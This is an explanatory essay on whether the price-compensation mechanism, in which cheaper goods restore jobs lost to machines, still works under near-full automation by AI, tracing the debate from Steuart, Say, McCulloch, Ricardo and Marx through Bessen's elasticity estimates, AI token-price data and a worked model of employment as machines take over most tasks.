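# Does the price-compensation mechanism survive the automation of nearly all tasks?

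## The argument that cheaper goods bring back lost jobs

Under the price-compensation mechanism, a labour-saving innovation lowers costs and then prices, so demand grows and firms hire people again to meet it. Economists have debated the mechanism since the eighteenth century, usually when new machines were putting people out of work, and it is one of the main reasons many of them do not expect machines to cause lasting unemployment.

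A small workshop shows how cheaper goods are supposed to bring back lost jobs. Ten people make 200 chairs a week. Each chair takes two hours of work at £10 an hour and, for simplicity, there are no other costs, so a chair sells for £20. Then the owner installs a machine, at negligible cost, that halves the work in a chair. If the workshop still makes 200 chairs, it needs only five people, and the other five lose their jobs. But a chair now costs £10 to make, and if rival workshops have the same machine, competition will bring the price down to £10 too. Buyers may then take 400 chairs, in which case the workshop needs ten people again. Or they may keep buying 200 and have £2,000 a week to spare. Suppose they spend it on restaurant meals, and the restaurants' only cost is staff paid £10 an hour. The restaurants then need 200 more hours of work a week, which is five jobs.

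The machine here is a process innovation, a way of making the same output with fewer inputs, usually less labour. A product innovation is a new thing to sell, and the same invention can be both. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz (2025), in *New Technologies and Employment*, give the example of an AI algorithm, which creates work for data scientists at the firm that designs it and may remove work for clerks at the bank that adopts it. The price-compensation mechanism concerns what happens to the saving when a firm, like the bank, adopts an innovation that saves labour.

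### From Steuart to Marx

Vivarelli (2007), in *Innovation and Employment*, traces the argument that cheaper goods bring back lost jobs to James Steuart, a Scottish political economist whose main work appeared in 1767. Steuart thought that machines gave work to many more people than they displaced, because cheap goods let whole trades expand. Iron works and saw mills, for instance, encouraged people to build. But he believed that machines introduced suddenly would leave people idle, and that the government should find them other work.

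In *A Treatise on Political Economy* (1803, revised up to 1826), the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued that making more of a product usually lowers its price, and that the lower price raises consumption enough for production to employ more workers than before, even though it is faster. Using printing as an example, he estimated that one printer did the work of 200 copyists, so the press must at first have put 199 of every 200 copyists out of work. Yet by his account there were soon more printers than there had been copyists, and he guessed that books came to employ a hundred times as many people as before, counting type-founders, paper-makers, bookbinders and booksellers. These are rough guesses, but they illustrate how much demand may have to grow, since readers had to take 200 times as many books just for printers to equal the old copyists in number.

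The fullest early version came from John Ramsay McCulloch, a Scottish economist close to David Ricardo, then the leading figure in the field. McCulloch was more doubtful at first. In 1820 he wrote that money invested in a machine displaces a larger sum previously spent on wages, and so initially lowers them, although he expected workers to gain in the end. Ricardo objected by letter that machinery never reduces the demand for labour. McCulloch came to agree, and in an 1821 article he declared that "no improvement of machinery can possibly diminish the demand for labour". *Technology and Unemployment*, a 2021 essay in the journal *Cultivar*, quotes this line as the start of what is still most economists' default view.

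Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, sets out the reasoning in McCulloch's 1821 article. McCulloch imagined an improvement that cut the price of cotton goods by nine-tenths and let one-tenth of the workers produce the old quantity. He argued that the other nine-tenths would still find work, because people would buy far more cotton goods at that price. If they did not, they would spend the savings on "an additional quantity of something else", and the cotton workers would find jobs making that once they had had time to move. These are the same two effects as in the chair example. By the time McCulloch and Ricardo argued about this in letters that June, Ricardo had changed his mind in the opposite direction and accepted that machinery could harm workers.

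Karl Marx gave the argument its name. In *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he attacked McCulloch, James Mill and several others for claiming that a machine which displaces workers always frees enough capital to employ the same workers again. Marx accepted that machinery in one industry could increase employment in others, but held that this had "nothing in common" with the theory he was attacking. In later usage, compensation theory is the broader claim that market forces lead to new jobs for the workers whom machines displace, and lower prices are one of several ways this might happen.

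Automation can also bring back jobs through routes other than lower prices. Building the machines employs people in the industry that supplies them. An innovating firm whose costs fall before its prices do earns extra profits, which it may invest in ways that create jobs. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which pushes wages down and makes people cheaper to hire in place of machines. New products create new industries. Vivarelli adds that strong unions win part of the saving for their members as higher pay, which the members then spend. Vivarelli concludes that compensation is always at work to some extent, but that nobody can assume in advance that it will be complete.

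### Five links

For lower prices to bring back the lost jobs, five things have to be true together.

1. The saving reaches buyers as a lower price.
2. Buyers then purchase more of something.
3. Making that something needs people.
4. The people who lost their jobs can do the work.
5. The work pays a wage they can live on.

Say had no doubt that the price would fall. An inventor might profit from a secret for some years, but no secret lasts, and competition would then lower the price by the full amount of the saving. His argument applies to markets with many competing firms. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz point out that where a few firms dominate, they may keep part of the saving. If the owner of the chair workshop has no rivals and keeps charging £20, buyers have nothing extra to spend. The owner makes an extra £2,000 a week in profit, and any new jobs depend on how the owner uses it.

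The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If a one percent cut in the price of chairs raises the number sold by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5. The workshop keeps all ten of its people only if the elasticity is at least 1, so that buyers go on spending £4,000 a week on chairs. If it is lower, buyers have to spend the rest of that money on other products for the lost jobs to be replaced. McCulloch was sure that they would, because he thought human wants were unlimited for everything except food and a few other goods.

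The chair example has so far left out the spending of the five dismissed workers. The buyers have gained £2,000 a week, but the workers have lost the same amount in wages, so the new restaurant meals may only replace what the chair-makers no longer buy. Vivarelli credits Thomas Malthus, Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi and John Stuart Mill with the point that the price mechanism begins with a fall in demand, which it has to make up for before it can add anything. If firms are pessimistic and put off spending, the jobs also come back late. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz argue that, because new machines keep arriving, a delay is enough to leave some people out of work at any given time.

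Even if buyers do spend the money, their spending creates work only when people are still needed to make what they buy. A task is a unit of work that an employer can assign to a person or a machine, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A chair-maker cuts wood, joins it, varnishes it and deals with customers, and a machine that does the cutting takes over one task and leaves the others. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have recast the old debate in terms of tasks. The displacement effect, as they call it, is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour in the remaining tasks when automation makes production cheaper. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz equate the productivity effect with the price-compensation mechanism. In the workshop, the displacement effect is the 200 hours of work no longer needed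 to make the original number of chairs, and the productivity effect is whatever work is added back because chairs are cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo also allow for new tasks, which did not exist before and which people, at least at first, do better than machines.

In a historical case Marx describes, a cheaper good created many jobs, but only for as long as the next stage of production needed people. When machines took over spinning, yarn became cheap and plentiful, and it was still woven on hand looms. Weavers' earnings rose, and by Marx's figure up to 800,000 people entered the trade. Then the power loom displaced them.

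Displaced workers also have to be able to do the new work, and early writers disagreed sharply about how easily they could move into it. In a chapter heading from 1830, McCulloch acknowledged only that machinery sometimes forced workmen to change their employments. Say wrote that most of the Normandy cotton spinners who smashed the new spinning jennies in 1789 eventually found places in the new cotton works. Marx thought such outcomes were rare, because years of doing one narrow operation had left workers worth little outside their old trade, and each industry had new young recruits every year who could fill its vacancies first. On his view, the number of jobs might recover completely without the people who lost theirs ever finding another.

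The real wage, meaning what a wage will buy, matters more than the sum of money paid. If a worker earns £400 a week and a week's shopping costs £200, the real wage is two weeks' shopping. If the wage then falls to £300 and the same shopping falls to £100, the real wage rises to three weeks' shopping. A fall in money wages therefore leaves workers worse off only if wages fall proportionally more than prices. This is the risk of restoring jobs through lower wages, because the jobs that come back may pay too little to live on.

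### Labour's share and the limits of automation

The labour share is the fraction of total income paid for work rather than to owners of capital or land. If an economy earns £100 and £60 of it goes in wages, the labour share is 60 percent. More machines can raise or lower this share. Two inputs, such as machines and labour, are gross complements if more of one raises the other's share of income, and gross substitutes if it lowers that share. Suppose a large stock of new machines raises the economy's income from £100 to £150. If total wages rise to £100, labour's share rises to two-thirds, and the two are gross complements. If total wages rise only to £75, the share falls to half, and they are gross substitutes. Workers in the second case still earn £15 more than before, so wages can rise while the labour share falls.

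All the historical cases above come from economies where machines did some tasks and people did the rest. Near-full automation goes further, and means that machines do most cognitive and physical tasks more cheaply than people, but some tasks still need people. Full automation means that machines can do every economically valuable task, even if people still do some of them.

Under near-full automation, the money that buyers save can still create jobs if enough of it goes on things that only people can make or do. Under full automation, the third link can fail, because more spending no longer has to mean more hiring. The price of chairs falls and buyers spend their £2,000 on meals, as McCulloch said they would, but machines can cook and serve the meals. An employer might still hire a person, but would have no reason to pay that person more than the machine costs.

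Say briefly considered the possibility that machinery would replace human labour altogether. He wrote that the population would not shrink, because total output would be the same. The poor would probably suffer less than before, he argued, because a slump would idle machines, which cannot starve, rather than workers. He did not explain in this passage how people without wages would pay for the products.

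### Better off, or back in work?

Say could leave that out because he, like McCulloch after him, treated as one question whether lower prices make people who have an income better off and whether they restore the jobs and wages lost to the machine. When all prices fall by 10 percent, anyone with a steady £400 a week can buy about 11 percent more, whether the £400 is a wage, a pension or rent. That gain doesn't require an employer to hire any displaced workers, and a person whose income has stopped gains nothing from the lower prices.

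Say thought consumers were the most important class because they included everyone, even producers, so what was good for consumers was good for all. McCulloch reasoned the same way in his letter to Ricardo of 5 June 1821. He wrote that the only thing that mattered about a machine was whether it made goods cheaper, and that if it did, it "must be profitable to every class of persons". Ricardo answered on 18 June that cheaper goods did not benefit the community in general if the machine also reduced employment, because fewer people could then buy them. McCulloch was right about everyone whose income stayed the same, but a displaced worker who lives only on wages benefits from cheaper goods only after being offered another job.

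## Whether savings in cost reach buyers as lower prices

McCulloch and Ricardo argued about what cheaper goods do for workers. But a machine that lowers the cost of making a good doesn't always lower the good's price. How far the price falls depends largely on how many firms can use the machine.

Suppose the ten chair-makers from the earlier example each run a one-person workshop in the same town, making 20 chairs a week and selling them at £20. One of them gets the machine that cuts the cost of a chair to £10. The other nine still need £20 to cover their work, so the price hardly changes and the owner of the machine earns almost £10 extra on every chair. That profit gives the others a reason to get the machine too. Once they have it, a workshop that charges £15 loses customers to one that charges £14, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to £10. The extra profit is then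 gone, and buyers get almost all of the saving.

A patent might instead limit the machine to three workshops, and the other seven would close because they could not match the price. Suppose buyers take 20 more chairs a week for every £1 off the price, and each of the three workshops chooses its output based on what the other two make. In this model, which the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, they settle on 100 chairs each at a price of £15. If one of them made 120 chairs, the price would fall to £14 and its weekly profit would drop from £500 to £480. If it made only 80, the price would rise to £16 and its profit would also be £480. None of them gains by changing its output alone, so they keep half the saving without any secret agreement. A workshop that had the machine to itself would earn the most by charging just under £20.

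| Workshops with the machine | Price of a chair | Chairs sold a week | Jobs making chairs | Extra profit a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £20 | 200 | 10 | £0 |
| All ten | £10 | 400 | 10 | £0 |
| Three | £15 | 300 | 7.5 | £1,500 |
| One | just under £20 | about 200 | about 5 | about £2,000 |

Other assumptions about demand would give other fractions, but fewer sellers usually means that less of the saving reaches buyers.

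### Costs and markups in American shops

A markup is the margin between a product's price and its marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. If costs fall and prices do not, the markup grows. In *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences*, Döpper, MacKay and colleagues (2024) studied markups on American consumer products from 2006 to 2019. They had prices and quantities for more than 100 product categories but no direct record of what the goods cost to make. So they estimated how readily buyers switched when prices changed, assumed that each firm set its most profitable price, and calculated the marginal cost at which the observed price would be the most profitable.

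Döpper and colleagues estimate that markups rose by about 30 percent on average, mainly because marginal costs fell. Real prices rose slightly. On these estimates, sellers kept most of the saving.

Mergers don't seem to be the main reason markups have risen. *Scalable Demand and Markups* attributes the rise in American markups from 2006 to 2018 much more to lower costs and less price-sensitive households than to changes in firm ownership. In food stores, Brand (2021) estimated that the median price elasticity of individual products shrank by 25 percent between 2006 and 2017, probably because better supply chains let shops stock more varieties for particular tastes. A shopper who has found exactly the right yoghurt is less likely to switch to one that costs 20p less, so the maker of the preferred yoghurt has less reason to pass on a fall in costs, even in a market with many sellers.

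These studies don't trace a particular saving through to the price buyers pay, and other things besides automation could have lowered costs. Their cost figures are also reliable only if firms set the most profitable price, as the studies assume. Economists disagree about how much markups have risen across the economy. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, cites an estimate by Gauti Eggertsson's team that revenue per dollar of cost, including the cost of capital, rose from about $1.10 to $1.20 between 1987 and 2015. That is one-sixth of the increase that Jan De Loecker and colleagues had found. ITIF also points out that few companies can charge only their marginal cost, because they have fixed costs to recover. For an AI developer, these include the cost of training a model.

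### The price of AI

A saving from AI passes through several firms before it reaches a household, and any of them may keep part of it. For example, a chip-maker sells to a data-centre owner, who rents computing power to a developer such as OpenAI. The developer sells access to its model to a bank, and the bank sells accounts to the public.

Developers have so far passed on much of their savings to buyers. They usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text typically a little shorter than a word. The median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Models improved over the same years, so the price of a given level of ability fell even faster. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models through tests of science, mathematics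 and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of thirteen each year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Gundlach and colleagues focus on the models that offer the best performance for their price, whereas Zhu averages across the models on sale, using list prices from 86 providers. On average, the price of a given level of ability fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 59 percent. Sellers seldom cut the price of an existing model. The whole decline came from new models that could do more for a similar price, and Zhu's index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. A business that looks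 for the cheapest adequate model has therefore seen prices fall far faster than Zhu's average. But a business that always wants the best model has had to pay more, since the cost of running the most advanced models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

Gundlach and colleagues also used open-weight models to try to separate falling costs from shrinking profit margins. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Prices of closed models, which their developers control, fell slightly faster than those of open-weight models. Better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall each year, more than either cheaper hardware or stronger competition. If open-weight prices follow costs, the developers of closed models passed on all their savings in this period and gave up some of their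 margin too.

Competition among AI developers intensified in 2026. On tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Ramp, a company that manages business spending, tracks what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic per million tokens. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that by October this was 48 percent below its February peak of $1.22. Both developers had cut prices, but the 48 percent figure overstates those cuts because it also reflects customers moving to simpler models or reusing stored text, which costs less. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said that a new model could move billions of dollars of spending from one provider to another within a month.

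The contribution of open-weight models is less clear. Phillips cites customers switching to them as one cause of the fall, but Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp's platform use open or Chinese models. Still, an open model that few customers use can limit what closed developers charge if customers could easily switch to it.

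Some of the price fall may not last, because investors are paying for it. In April 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) described developers as selling tokens at a loss and looking to raise prices. By June, a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cover use that would cost as much as $14,000 at per-token prices, according to *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026). In November, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) described a still-widening gap between what AI costs to provide and what companies can charge for it. Prices below cost help buyers, but they cannot continue once investors want their money back.

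### Chips and other scarce inputs

The companies that sell AI chips have done much better than the developers. NVIDIA, the leading designer of these chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. It kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products (a gross margin of 74.8 percent). After research and other operating expenses, its operating profit was $77.5 billion. The gross margin was slightly higher than a year earlier, so rivals had not yet forced NVIDIA to give it up.

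Companies that rent out chips have also gained. The rental price of the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September 2026, according to the South Korean report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Newer chips should have made the H100 cheaper, but firms that could not get enough of them were renting old ones. The price is volatile, so one month's rise is weak evidence of a trend, but Phillips also found that chip rentals became more expensive over 2026 while tokens became cheaper.

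Chip rents can rise while the cost of the work chips do falls, because each chip does more work. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity, so each unit of computing did about 77 percent more work. If a chip costs 20 percent more to rent and does 77 percent more work, the cost of each piece of work falls by about a third. It would have fallen by more than 40 percent if the rent had not changed, and the chip's owner keeps the difference. Owners of finished data centres or reliable electricity supplies can also keep part of the savings while these are scarce.

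Cheaper tokens lower the bank's costs, but its customers benefit only if banks compete for them. In the American markup studies, makers of consumer goods seem to have kept most of their earlier savings, so banks may also keep theirs.

### Profits that firms keep

Profit that a firm keeps is still somebody's income. The owners of the three workshops in the example could spend their £1,500 a week on restaurant meals, as the buyers might have done, or invest it in a new business. Many economists have therefore argued that total demand is about the same whether buyers or owners get the saving.

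If firms keep the savings as profit, demand is fully maintained only if the owners spend or invest all the money without much delay. Vivarelli links this assumption to Say's law, the doctrine that supply creates its own demand. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz object that a firm with gloomy expectations may postpone investment. Pessimism has not held back investment in AI, where the largest American cloud companies were on track for about $800 billion of capital spending in 2026, by the Goldman Sachs figures that Phillips cites. NVIDIA, however, paid shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and share buybacks in its October quarter, equal to 43 percent of its net income. The money from buybacks goes to the people who sell the shares, and they may use it to buy other shares. It adds to demand for goods only when somebody spends it on goods or invests it in something new. Ricardo and Marx both had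 doubts about whether such investment would employ people.

### When machines do most of the work

Under near-full automation, wages make up a smaller part of the cost of most goods. Much of the remaining cost is for materials, land, energy and the computing capacity that AI systems need. Goods could become much cheaper, but only if the owners of these inputs have to compete.

Suppose the only cost of making a chair is its last hour of human work, at £10, and a robot takes over that work using compute that costs £2 to supply. If many firms sell compute, competition brings the price of the chair down to about £2. If one firm controls all the compute, it can charge the workshops almost £10, because they would go back to hiring people only if compute cost more than £10. The chair then still sells for almost £10, so buyers save almost nothing even though the chair-makers have lost their wages.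 Competition between workshops can't lower the price further, because they all pay the same for compute.

Even an input with many owners can be expensive if there is too little of it. A high price for chips or electricity gives firms a reason to build more factories and power stations, which should bring the price down, although that can take years. Nobody can make more land in the middle of a city, so if automation makes people richer and they compete for the same sites, rents there could rise even as the price of chairs falls.

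## Whether an automated industry grows enough to keep its workers

Even if competition passes all of the savings on to buyers, they may not buy enough extra to keep everyone in the industry employed. Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, imagined machines that let the same workers make four times as many stockings while demand for stockings only doubled. Half the workers could then make all the stockings people wanted, and the other half would lose their jobs. Ricardo used the example in 1821 to explain his earlier belief that the capital that had employed the displaced workers would then employ them to make something else.

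Marx imagined power looms that made 400,000 yards of cloth with fewer weavers than had made 100,000 yards by hand. Sales grow twice as much here as in Ricardo's example, but weavers still lose their jobs, because each remaining weaver makes more than four times as much cloth. If output did not grow, Marx argued, total labour would have to fall, even counting the people who built the looms and mined the coal for them. If that work took as much labour as the looms saved, machine-made cloth would be no cheaper than handwoven cloth.

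Marx accepted that workers could return if the business grew enough. Suppose a firm spends £500 a week, of which £300 pays 300 workers. After it brings in machinery, only a fifth of its spending goes on wages, so it employs 100. If its total spending tripled, it would employ 300 people again, and if it quadrupled, it would employ 400. He also found a case where growth had fallen short. Between 1860 and 1865, factories in one English inspection district increased their number of power looms by 11 percent but employed 5.5 percent fewer people. But the American Civil War disrupted the cotton supply in those years, so machinery may not have been the only cause.

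### The elasticity rule

An industry's employment equals the quantity it sells divided by the quantity each worker produces. Suppose labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and competition keeps the price equal to the cost. If each worker produces 1 percent more, a unit needs about 1 percent less labour, so its price falls by about 1 percent. The quantity sold then rises by ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, and employment changes by about ε − 1 percent. Employment rises by half a percent if the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by half a percent if it is 0.5. It rises only if the elasticity is above 1, which in the chair workshops means buyers spend more than the original £4,000 a week.

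For larger changes, the percentages compound. If output per worker is multiplied by A and the elasticity ε stays constant, employment is multiplied by A^(ε−1). In the stocking trade, A is 4. If the price falls to a quarter and demand only doubles, the elasticity is 0.5, so employment is multiplied by 4^(−0.5) and halves, as in Ricardo's example.

Labour is rarely the only cost of a product, so the price usually falls by a smaller percentage than the labour used to make it. A better loom, for example, doesn't make cotton cheaper. If wages are half the cost of a product, using 1 percent less labour per unit lowers its price by only half a percent, and the price elasticity of demand has to exceed 2 before employment rises. The same threshold applies if wages are the whole cost but sellers keep half the saving. Calvino and Virgillito (2016), in *The Innovation-Employment nexus*, count both price-sensitive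 demand and competitive markets among the conditions for the price mechanism to work.

### Cotton, steel and cars

The elasticity of demand for a product can change a great deal over time. In *Automation and Jobs*, the economist James Bessen (2017) studied cotton cloth, steel and motor vehicles in the United States, with records going back as far as 1810. He measured output in yards, tons and numbers of vehicles, added net imports and divided by the population to find how much the average American used. He compared this with output per hour of work, which he used in place of the price. For cotton and steel, where he had price data, output per hour was closely related to the price.

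Bessen fitted a demand curve to each industry and estimated the elasticity at the start and end of the data. He describes the results as very rough, but the estimated declines in elasticity are large.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans used a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed far more workers. In the later twentieth century, output per hour kept rising, but demand did not keep up. The number of production workers making broad-woven cloth in the United States fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. In steel, it fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000.

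Bessen explains the reversal with an idea from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote in 1844 that people value different uses of the same good differently. Someone will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but will buy cloth curtains only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, many people have uses for it that they can't quite afford, so a price cut raises demand a lot. Once they have the clothes and curtains they want, a further cut raises it only a little.

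The chair buyers in the earlier example behave the same way, buying 20 more chairs a week for every £1 off the price. If better tools keep reducing the labour needed to make a chair, and competition makes producers pass on every saving, employment first rises and then falls.

| Hours of work in a chair | Price | Elasticity at that price | Chairs sold a week | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £20 | 2 | 200 | 10 |
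| 1.5 | £15 | 1 | 300 | 11.25 |
| 1 | £10 | 0.5 | 400 | 10 |
| 0.5 | £5 | 0.2 | 500 | 6.25 |

Bessen's curves fit the rise and fall of employment in all three industries well, though less so after 1995 in textiles and after 1982 in steel, when Americans were importing more clothes and machinery made from foreign cloth and steel. He attributes 71 percent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011 to output per worker rising faster than demand, but only about a third of those lost after 1995. Three industries are a small sample, and because people were getting richer throughout, the curves can't fully separate the effect of lower prices from that of higher incomes.

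If satisfied demand is the explanation, new technology should eliminate more jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere, because demand for most manufactured goods is already largely satisfied. Bessen tested this using surveys from 1984 onwards that asked Americans whether they used a computer at work. In manufacturing, computer use was associated with a loss of about 3 percent of jobs a year. In other industries, it was associated with job growth about 1 percent a year faster, although that link was weak. He adjusted for imports and, in some estimates, for how easily firms could move the work abroad, but industries that buy many computers may differ in other ways he didn't measure.

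### The Jevons paradox and labour

People who expect AI to create jobs often appeal to a nineteenth-century argument about coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically would reduce the amount burned. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron to less than a third of the earlier amount, and their total use of coal had then risen tenfold, so they must have been making more than thirty times as much iron. Economists now call this rise in total use after a gain in efficiency the Jevons paradox. It follows from the elasticity rule with coal in place of labour.

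Jevons himself applied the argument to labour. He wrote that new machinery put people out of work "for the moment", but that demand for the cheaper products eventually created more work than before. His example was seamstresses, who he said had perhaps never been harmed by the sewing machine and had often earned more because of it. Two years later, Marx used the same trade to make the opposite point, writing that cheap machine-made cloth had kept increasing the number of seamstresses until the sewing machine appeared.

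A machine can make a worker more productive or replace her. A seamstress with a sewing machine is like coal in a more efficient engine, because she is still needed and now produces more. A machine that sews without her is like an engine that runs on oil, which burns no coal however many are sold. Steele and Cruz (2026) therefore argue in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* that the Jevons paradox applies to jobs only if demand responds strongly to price and the technology is a poor substitute for workers.

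Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects cheaper legal, consulting and financial services to attract so many new customers that these fields will employ more people. Earlier office technology had mixed effects. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, notes that the number of American paralegals grew as software took over the search through legal documents. Angelo points out that accounting software destroyed many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew, and that the new work went to a smaller number of highly trained accountants. Elastic demand can therefore make an industry grow without saving its existing workers' jobs.

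Software is probably the best current test, because AI is especially good at programming. In *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*, Newport sets out the hopeful argument, which starts with a programmer who can now do the work of five. Companies might dismiss four programmers in five, but software would also become much cheaper, so they might want more of it. By the elasticity rule, they would keep all five only if they wanted at least five times as much software. Many small tasks that never justified the cost of a program might now do so. According to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), whether these tasks add up to enough is still an empirical question.

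*The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) reports that the United States had more developers per capita in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that American software job listings rose 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related posts, but employment among young developers fell 20 percent. There are also signs of substitution in freelance work. Steele and Cruz cite a study in which freelance postings for writing and programming fell by about 21 percent between 2023 and 2025.

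An elasticity of demand above 1 would produce more developers, but AI may not yet have removed much of the work in a finished program. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the job into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it, and argue that AI mainly speeds up the building. If building were 40 percent of the work and AI did all of it at almost no cost, a program would need 40 percent less human work, and demand would have to grow by only two-thirds to keep everyone employed. Narayanan and Kapoor think deciding and delivering will resist automation even as AI becomes more capable. If they are wrong, today's employment figures are a poor guide to future employment.

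Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, expects more software and fewer developers. He argues that companies run short of good ideas before they run short of programmers, and that much of the new software will come from restaurant owners and teachers who build it with AI without hiring a developer. Software use would then grow enormously without increasing the number of developers.

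Evidence from other occupations also suggests that the kind of automation matters. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records up to September 2025 and found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The falls were concentrated where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it. Steele and Cruz mention newer research that attributes the decline in junior hiring more to remote work, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they left out jobs that people can do remotely.

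Computing power may also be the resource whose use expands. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models firms that respond to cheaper tokens by adopting more elaborate AI agents, which use so many more tokens that total spending on tokens can rise. The Jevons paradox then applies as it did to coal, but the extra money goes to compute suppliers.

### When machines take over part of the work

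Bessen's rule treats a new machine as something that makes each worker more productive and leaves out what the machine costs to run. That cost matters more as machines take over more of the work. Suppose they do a share θ (theta) of the work in each unit of a product, at a fraction k of what people would cost for the same work. Let the original cost of a unit be 1. The human part now costs 1 − θ and the machine part costs θk, which together make 1 − θ(1 − k). If competition brings the price down to this level and the elasticity stays constant at ε, sales multiply by the new price raised to the power −ε. Each unit needs only 1 − θ as much human work as before, so with wages fixed:

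employment relative to the start = (1 − θ) × [1 − θ(1 − k)]^(−ε)

In the table, the elasticity is 2 and machines cost a tenth as much as people. Every column except the first is relative to a starting value of 1.

| Share of work that machines do | Price | Sales | Human work in each unit | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 27.7 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
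| 0.99 | 0.109 | 84 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 0.999 | 0.101 | 98 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Employment peaks when machines do about 89 percent of the work and drops below its starting level at about 98.8 percent. The price can't fall below 0.1, because the machines cost that much, so sales can't grow more than a hundredfold, but the human work in each unit can fall to zero. When the machines' share rises from 90 to 99 percent, human work per unit falls to a tenth, while sales only triple. When it rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, human work per unit falls to a tenth again, and sales rise by just 17 percent.

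If machines cost nothing, the price would fall in proportion to the human work in each unit. The formula would then reduce to Bessen's rule, and with an elasticity above 1, employment would keep rising until the last task was automated. If machines cost something, the elasticity must exceed 1/(1 − k) for employment to rise even when automation begins. That threshold is 1.11 in the table, but it would be 2 if machines cost half as much as people.

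Employment in this industry would nearly triple by the time machines did 90 percent of the work, then fall by 70 percent as they took over the next nine percentage points. Job growth during partial automation therefore doesn't show what will happen when automation is nearly complete, even if nothing about the buyers or the machines changes.

There is very little historical evidence about what happens when automation is nearly complete. Bessen followed the 271 occupations in the American census of 1950 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. He limited his forecasts to the following ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace people completely in many more occupations. In those occupations, he wrote, demand would no longer affect employment.

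A higher elasticity postpones the fall in employment. With an elasticity of 3, employment is still almost eight times its starting level when machines do 99 percent of the work, but it is about equal to its starting level at 99.9 percent and a tenth of it at 99.99 percent. Cheaper machines also postpone the fall, which is important for AI because its price has been falling fast. If machines cost a hundredth as much as people and the elasticity is 2, employment at 99 percent automation is about 25 times its starting level.

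But for that to happen, buyers would have to want about 2,500 times as much of the product, and Bessen's three industries suggest that demand usually levels off long before that. The chair buyers also have an elasticity of 2 at the original price of £20, but theirs falls as chairs get cheaper. If machine work cost a tenth as much as human work, employment in the chair workshops would peak only 9 percent above its starting level, when machines did 22 percent of the work. By the time machines did 90 percent, about a quarter of the original jobs would be left.

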